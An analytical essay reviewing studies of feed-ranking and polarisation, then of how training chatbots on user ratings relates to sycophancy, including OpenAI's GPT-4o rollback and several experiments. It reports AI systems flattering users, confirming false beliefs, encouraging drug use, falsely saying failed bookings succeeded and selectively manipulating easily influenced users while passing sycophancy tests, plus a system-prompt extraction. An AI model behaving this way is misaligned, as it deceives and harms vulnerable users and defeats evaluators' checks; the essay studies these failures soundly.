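If ranking can push opinions one way, it might also make people less hostile. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to propose better algorithms. They chose three entries, added two of their own and tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people, or left them alone in the control group. The five algorithms were:

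- *Uprank Bridging*, which moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which also moved down insults, attacks on people's identities and moral outrage.
- *Diverse Approval*, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
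- *Challenging Stereotypes*, which replaced political posts with ones where liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- *Add News*, which inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

The first three are versions of bridging-based ranking, an idea that could also apply to ratings of AI models. None of them counted actual approval from people who disagreed with each other. The first two scored the language of a post, and *Diverse Approval* relied on a prediction. So they are fair tests of whether such content helps, but weaker tests of whether votes from opposing sides could identify it.

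Averaged over all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This is a very small effect. On a bell curve, it would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to the 49th. As part of this change, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, each on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues describe this generously, pointing out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so their algorithms undid about two and a half years of growth.

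The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers planned to examine ten outcomes, and the fall in polarisation only passed the usual threshold for significance. They found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news. All five algorithms appeared to reduce polarisation, which is somewhat reassuring, but the reduction was significant for only two, *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*. It was not significant for *Diverse Approval*, the algorithm closest to the usual idea of bridging.

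On average, the new algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking had not maximised the time people spent there. X, at least, might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing engagement.

Users reported a slightly worse experience on average. *Add News* had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, a fall of 0.044 standard deviations, but also the largest fall in reported user experience, 0.068. A company that chose among these feeds by asking users how they liked them might have rejected one of the two that worked. But *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation almost as much without a significant fall in user experience.

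### Why Facebook and Instagram users didn't change

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on Meta's platforms removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertising, and these also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

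These results look less contradictory once we compare what each study changed and when it asked people about their feelings:

| Study | Change to the feed | When people answered | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked rather than newest tweets | After each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse about opponents |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | After about seven weeks | None detected |
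| Meta's chronological-feed study | Algorithm off | Two weeks to three months after the start | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | During a six-month experiment | Party gap 1.5 points smaller |

The findings of the audit and the Meta study could both be correct. Twitter users in the audit answered soon after reading a tweet, and a person can be briefly annoyed with Republicans without thinking any worse of them later.

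Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect in the Meta study or on X. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm led them to, the harm or benefit may already have happened before it is turned off. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had presumably been using ranked feeds for years, and their attitudes still shifted slightly.

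Another possibility is that a chronological feed is too blunt a change. It removes some hostile posts, but it also removes or adds many posts unrelated to hostility. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, argue that researchers should change the specific content they suspect of polarising people. Stray and colleagues report that Piccardi's experiment, which moved such posts down on X for ten days, reduced the gap between party ratings by 2.1 points. The two effects are similar in size, which makes it less likely that either is due to chance.

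Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners and algorithms. Nobody has run the X experiment on Facebook, so we don't know whether turning Facebook's algorithm on for new users would have changed their opinions.

The simplest explanation may be that the effects are usually small. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that people overestimate the average user's exposure to problematic content and the role of algorithms in it. On Bluesky, only 6% of posts were toxic, so even a feed that doubled that share would have left most posts non-toxic. But all these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, so they couldn't show what would happen if politicians and journalists started writing for a different algorithm. That effect might be larger.

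In the Meta experiments, Facebook and Instagram users engaged less when their feeds changed, but their political attitudes stayed much the same. These results wouldn't make engagement a better measure of opinion even if they applied everywhere.

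## What happened when chatbot companies used ratings from their users

Chatbot companies rarely explain how they use ratings, though Meta published its trial with hearts. OpenAI gave its fullest explanation after a ChatGPT update went wrong in public.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. More seriously, the model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, as OpenAI later acknowledged. Late on 27 April, the company tried to reduce the problem by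 editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the update on users before releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, report that engineers built many versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and then ran A/B tests on those. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

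Some of the employees who chat with each new model before its release thought that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it.

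The company launched HH because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, since measured preferences from real users favored HH and the case against it was the unease of a few employees. The mistake was to treat users' preference for HH, which the A/B test may have measured correctly, as enough evidence that HH was better for them.

The people whose complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH were probably no more representative than the people in the test. They were OpenAI's most vocal users, and their complaints didn't show how many of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week agreed with them. But a complaint can be useful without being representative, and the answer about the cereal cafe was enough to show that something was wrong with the model.

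### Which change was to blame?

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one possible cause. The update added a reward signal based on these ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other changes. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

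Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.08 points in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.04 after two changes. After the third, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training starts to favour it. Undoing any one of the three changes would fix the problem in this example, so no single change is the cause.

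OpenAI could have measured what each of the three changes contributed by training eight versions of the model, one for every combination of changes, and comparing their sycophancy. Its account includes no such comparison, so the effect of the ratings remains unknown.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer diagnosis, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt that the new reward was the whole cause.

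The previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI restored it anyway, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the company added the new reward only in April, that reward can't explain the flattery in GG, which dates from March. Ratings might still have contributed, since OpenAI said it routinely used thumbs data to shape its models.

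Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one supposedly included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe".

### Is a thumbs-down more useful than a thumbs-up?

OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because, in its view, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, responded that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because we don't understand all the ways it can fail.

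These views are compatible, since OpenAI was defending the thumbs-down button and Lowe was criticising the thumbs-up. A user might click thumbs-down because the code didn't run or the model invented a book, and the company can check complaints like these. It's much harder to check whether a user clicked thumbs-up because the answer was good or because it complimented them.

Some evidence suggests that both buttons carry information. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a test in which paid workers judged messages from a research chatbot that people had used in 2022. The workers called messages with a thumbs-up "good" more often than other messages, and those with a thumbs-down much less often. This gives OpenAI's position limited support, because the workers may have liked flattery as much as the users did. The older chatbot also probably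 made more of the obvious mistakes that are easiest to detect through ratings.

Ratings have also helped to reduce false answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on such answers, along with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 make things up less often than its predecessor. OpenAI could check for these factual errors without relying on users' opinions.

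Training only on thumbs-down clicks would not remove Lowe's worry. People may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because they don't like it, and a model could learn to avoid those clicks by agreeing with users.

### Who gives ratings, and how often

In Meng's formula, the error depends on how raters differ from other users, but no major chatbot company appears to have published a comparison of the two groups. Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote in 2024 that there was no public information on how many ChatGPT users gave feedback or what those users were like.

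A few papers do report how often people click:

| Chatbot | Share of messages rated | Share of conversations with a rating | Share of users who rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant (hearts only) | 0.1% | – | – |
| Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers | 0.6% | 2% | – |
| Research chatbot, 2022 | 4.8% | 19% | 31% |

The Cider Chat figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). The research chatbot's figures cover only people who agreed to share their data, who may have been unusually willing to help. The products are too different for the table to show a trend, but it does show how much the choice of denominator matters. A company could truthfully report that nearly a third of the research chatbot's users gave ratings, or that fewer than 5% of its messages received one.

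Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn more about who gives ratings. About three-quarters had given a thumbs rating, but this is poor evidence about ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers sought people who had given feedback and recruited partly through enthusiast forums. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a rating, though the link was weak. Of the 78 people who had given no feedback of any kind, about a third said they hadn't known they could, so their silence didn't reflect how satisfied they were.

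If heavy users give more of the ratings, a company will get more feedback from people who already like its chatbot enough to use it every day than from occasional users, and no further feedback from people who tried it once and left. The survey was too unrepresentative to show how large this imbalance is.

Outside researchers may eventually be able to measure how users who rate chatbot responses differ from those who don't. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude usage. It concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' questions rather than those of independent researchers. Comparing raters with other users would be a good use of such access.

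### How Claude users rated risky conversations

Anthropic's own researchers have studied what people approve of in real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could disempower users in one of three ways:

- *Reality distortion*, where the user could come to believe something false. Claude might confirm, for example, that the user's colleagues are secretly following them.
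- *Value judgment distortion*, where the user hands moral judgments to the AI. Claude might declare the user's partner "toxic" instead of helping them decide what they think.
- *Action distortion*, where the user hands over a personal decision or action. Claude might write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged.

They first examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another graded each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary.

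The researchers then applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of all the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and this was true for all three kinds of risk. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise only because people rate personal advice more generously than coding help.

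Timing could explain some of the difference, however. The comparison used one average for the whole period, but the shares of thumbs-up and risky conversations were both higher towards the end. The monthly share of thumbs-up never exceeded 83.7%, so timing could explain at most about four percentage points of the gap.

The grading could also have favoured conversations with happy users. The instructions for the first filter were to keep conversations in which users seemed disproportionately grateful, and grateful users presumably give more thumbs-up. The second model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. Random errors would usually hide a real difference, while errors related to the user's mood could either hide a real difference or create a false one.

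### When users acted on the advice

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a risk had become real, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. The share of thumbs-up was much lower than average in conversations with signs of actual value judgment distortion or action distortion, but still higher than average in those with signs of actual reality distortion. Anthropic says approval reversed once users appeared to have acted, except when they had adopted false beliefs.

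The result depends heavily on how the researchers identified these cases, so it is weak evidence that people like bad advice until they follow it. For value judgments, the grading instructions required the user to express regret, discomfort or disavowal, so low ratings are to be expected. For false beliefs, one accepted sign was thanking Claude for opening the user's eyes, which is what a satisfied user would say. The study can't measure how often people who follow Claude's advice come to regret it, because the count leaves out those who regretted it later or never told Claude.

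The finding on false beliefs still matters to anyone who uses ratings to detect harm. A person convinced of a conspiracy doesn't know anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to click thumbs-down.

Users may regret using a response only after they have rated it. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT users in 2023 could not change their feedback once they had submitted it. If someone gave a thumbs-up to a draft of a message to their sister, then sent it and started a family row, the thumbs-up would have stayed on record.

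These records also can't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval, because users never saw the more careful answers Claude might have given instead. People who seek reassurance may give good ratings whatever answers they get, or may have rated a conversation well because another part of it helped them. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving similar users different answers.

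The monthly figures are just as hard to interpret. The share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Over the study period, risky conversations also became more common among those that users rated, particularly after May 2025. Users may have started to prefer riskier conversations, or newer models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people clicked thumbs-down to report them. Fewer such reports would raise the share of thumbs-up and leave personal conversations, where the risks are greatest, as a larger part of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

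A bias in raw ratings need not carry over fully into a model. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times and selected the answers that the reward model scored highest. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, although the raw ratings had seemed to favour them strongly.

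### What companies say they do now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases with behavior problems, even if users prefer them in A/B tests. It also said it might let volunteers try some models before launch. The sycophancy tests are the most useful of these changes because they measure a fault that satisfied users won't report. Volunteers may catch other faults, but they are another self-selected group.

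OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It gives no details, so we don't know whether, or how much, thumbs ratings still affect training. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

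Return visits are better evidence than time spent, for the reasons Kleinberg and colleagues give. But HH did well on return visits too, so the launch would still have gone ahead if it had been judged on them. Frequent use also doesn't show that people are thriving. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company would be wrong to count their return visits as success.

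Commercial pressure makes that mistake more likely. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company's newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic are more cautious about ratings. They warn that thumbs data could create bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models", their term for reward models. It is unclear from this wording whether Anthropic trains on such data. The researchers recommend methods that account for how users fare over a longer period. Google's Gemini has feedback buttons similar to ChatGPT's, but their presence doesn't show what Google does with the ratings.

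Altman has called for "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this to mean boosting engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. That may be right, but the phrase could also mean using ratings to find faults while giving ratings less influence over training.

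## Experiments on whether rewarding approval makes models more agreeable

Ratings teach a chatbot to flatter its users only if people approve of agreement that doesn't serve them and training on their approval makes the model agree more. The GPT-4o update could not show whether either condition holds, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Researchers have since tested the two conditions separately, and the results are more mixed than the usual account of flattery suggests.

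### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, each participant read one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and imagined having written it. The researchers had chosen posts where the top comment blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Each participant then read an AI response that either defended or blamed the writer.

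In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

In both experiments, participants rated responses from the version that took their side 9% higher for quality, trusted that version 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, people who had talked to it also rated their own behaviour as 25% more right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Users of the two versions were about equally likely to describe their chatbot as objective or fair, so a company could not have identified the biased version from complaints about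 bias.

This is good evidence that people prefer support to condemnation, but weaker evidence that they prefer flattery to balanced advice, because neither experiment included a balanced chatbot. Many people would give a lower rating to an adviser that called their conduct morally unacceptable, whether or not they enjoy flattery. The difference in quality ratings was also small for such an extreme contrast, at about half a point on a seven-point scale.

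The live experiment also can't show how much harm the agreeable chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody heard the other person's side. The agreeable version may have talked some people out of apologies they owed, but the critical version may also have talked others into unwarranted ones.

### When more agreement made a chatbot less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a more realistic comparison. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger or what someone's tax bill would be. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of their decisions without help, a third after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and a third after talking to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident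 in the way they're leaning".

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with the extra instruction. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from one to five and said whether they wanted the same one again. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The share of participants who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users always reward more agreement. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger effect, raising usefulness ratings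 by 0.18 points.

Compared with having no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. It also narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to widen that gap. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot mentioned enough things people had overlooked to outweigh its bias towards people's first ideas.

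The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap. It made people more certain of their answers but seemed to reduce their errors by less than the ordinary version did, though this difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. Extra agreement therefore seems to have made the advice less helpful while increasing people's confidence. Many of the tasks, such as deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether people's decisions on them improved.

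The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like agreement only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots are already close to the level users like best. If that is right, training on ratings would make a harsh chatbot more agreeable but might make a very agreeable one less so.

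The subject probably matters too. Someone who has fallen out with a friend has more reason to want reassurance than someone estimating a stranger's tax bill. To find where approval peaks, researchers would have to test several levels of agreement on the same personal problem, which neither study did.

### When users can't tell the difference

Approval can also fail to distinguish helpful answers from merely agreeable ones. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix two faulty models, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each model. Every student used both a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one that politely corrected them.

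Students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. They also did significantly worse at the task when using the agreeable one. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 17 of the 24 said they noticed no difference.

With so few students, equal ratings could hide a modest preference for either chatbot. Bo and colleagues also used an answer key to identify each student's misconceptions and told both chatbots what they were, which gave the corrective chatbot an advantage that ordinary ones lack. The study therefore probably exaggerates how much better a candid chatbot would do in everyday use. But the advantage also makes the equal ratings more striking, because students rated the corrective chatbot no higher even though it was unusually well informed.

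Ratings like these would not teach a model to be sycophantic, but they also wouldn't stop it from becoming sycophantic for some other reason. A company that relied on them to approve a release would miss the sycophancy.

### What choices between two answers reward

The best-known evidence that approval causes sycophancy comes from the paired judgements that companies use to train reward models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic began by showing that five AI assistants from three companies were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

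To see whether people's preferences might be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that splits the difference between two scores into separate parts:

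P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature counts. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

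Training can magnify a small preference. Suppose two answers are identical except that one agrees with the user, and people choose the agreeable one 56% of the time, six points above chance. Its score will be about 0.24 higher. A training method that keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep the agreeable one every time, even though people chose the other 44% of the time. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so agreement decides which one is kept only when their scores are otherwise close.

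The effect of rewarding approval depends on what else the reward model has learned. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers and to train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they added an explicit request for the truth to the user's side of the conversation, the answers that the same reward model scored highest were more truthful. The reward model evidently contained some information about which answers were true but did not always give it enough weight.

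One problem with counting agreement is that users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader judge both whether each claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF, the source of the 2023 study's data, comes from crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena records votes by real users of a public website for comparing models. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values.

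The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the claim that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. The averages support this conclusion. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, and in many of those wins it agreed with something true.

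But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims matters more here than the average. Of the three groups, Arena's users are the most like people clicking a thumbs-up, and they favoured validation most when those claims were invalid. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. People may want more reassurance when a problem is their own, which would also help explain the difference between Cheng's results and Conlon and Schwardmann's. This is only a possibility, because the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the requests people made and the models that answered them.

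### Training on simulated users

None of this shows what a model learns when a company trains it directly on users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, and another language model gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, talked to these users, learned from the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and then talked to them again.

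In one setting, users asked for support with a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. In another, they asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which only the chatbot could see. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to say that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave nearly everyone else proper advice.

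Feedback from the other 98% of users could not outweigh this small group's approval because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. Among 100 users, for example, two might be easily influenced. Harmful encouragement would earn an extra thumbs-up from each of those two and lose one from each of the others. Encouraging everyone would therefore gain two and lose 98, so training would discourage it, but encouraging only the two would gain two and lose none. Training for approval thus favours encouraging only the easily influenced users, however few there are, as long as the model can recognise them and encounters them often enough to learn.

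In this respect, user ratings are riskier than judgements by paid annotators. Users describe their own lives to the model, while an annotator rating someone else's conversation usually reveals nothing personal. The harm would be hard to detect. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy tests on the chatbot trained with 2% easily influenced users, and it scored the same as before training. An A/B test would show only a slight rise in average approval, which a company might well count as a success.

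The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data was often more effective. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

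The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of bad advice. They reasonably argue that the exact number matters little if 2% is enough. But real people rate less consistently than simulated users, and very few rate at all, so it might be much harder for a model to learn from a small group of them.

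El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated people, but as an audience rather than as users. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions.

The trained models became more persuasive and usually less honest. The most alarming result was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, a 188.6% increase, alongside a win rate of 57.5% against the untrained version. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, false or misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 2.6% for Llama. Most of the harmful behaviours increased, but usually only slightly.

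El and Zou also tested some of the sales pitches on real people, who chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests the simulated shoppers' tastes were somewhat realistic, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches, which were rare in both versions.

Part of the change in the trained models may also have come from further training on their own writing, regardless of which messages the audience chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much was due to the audience's choices. Even with that comparison, El and Zou would provide more evidence about approval and honesty than about sycophancy, because misleading a customer is different from agreeing with one.

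### What Meta's hearts taught its assistant

Meta's trial is more realistic than either simulation because the hearts came from real users. Its three versions of the assistant differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, so that weight probably caused the differences in their behavior.

Software that measures emotional tone confirmed that the style was bubblier. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their answers were about the same length as before, so longer answers can't explain the increase in hearts. The increase was largest for role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

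Han and colleagues did not test whether the assistant had become more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Two flaws they found in the reward suggest it might have, because a reward with these flaws does little to encourage a model to contradict someone. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference.

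But a cheerful assistant can still disagree with users. The corrective chatbot in the debugging experiment was friendly too, and Meta's separate rewards for helpfulness and safety may have kept its assistant honest. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Rewarding hearts clearly made Meta's assistant warmer, but it is still unclear whether this also made it more sycophantic.

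### Models that were sycophantic before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the usual explanation that preference training makes models sycophantic. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn that conclusion from tests of finished models. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy before and after preference training in three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

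They used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated. The third measured how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice, for instance by validating them or avoiding direct guidance. The table gives the scores just before and just after preference training:

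| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with a stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

In every comparison, the earlier model scored at least 92% as high as the later one. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points.

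Most of the behaviour therefore came from earlier training. Models that had only learned to continue text already agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. After training on examples of good answers, that figure was 8 to 20 points higher and scores for protecting users' self-image were about 30 points higher, but the models abandoned correct answers less often.

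To look for the source of sycophancy in the training data, Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside each model associated with agreeing with the user. They measured how strongly different training texts produced it. The example answers produced it about as strongly as the preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model consisted of example answers. However, the highest-scoring texts often described named characters and used words such as "glad" and "fun", so the researchers may have been measuring cheerfulness as well as sycophancy.

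These results make it hard to argue that sycophancy usually begins in preference training, but they don't rule out approval as a cause.

Yang and colleagues tested curated preference data, which are fixed sets of better and worse answers assembled by developers. They did not test ratings from live users, who choose whether to click, have a stake in the answer and reveal things about themselves as they talk. The risk that Williams and colleagues found depends on the model recognising which users will reward bad advice, and a model trained on a fixed set of other people's conversations has much less opportunity to do so.

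The 92% figure comes from Tülu 3, whose rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. Preference training cut the model's disagreement nearly in half, from 15.2% to 8.0%, which is a larger change than the agreement rates suggest. A model that already agrees this often can't become much more agreeable, and the experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to a model that started out candid.

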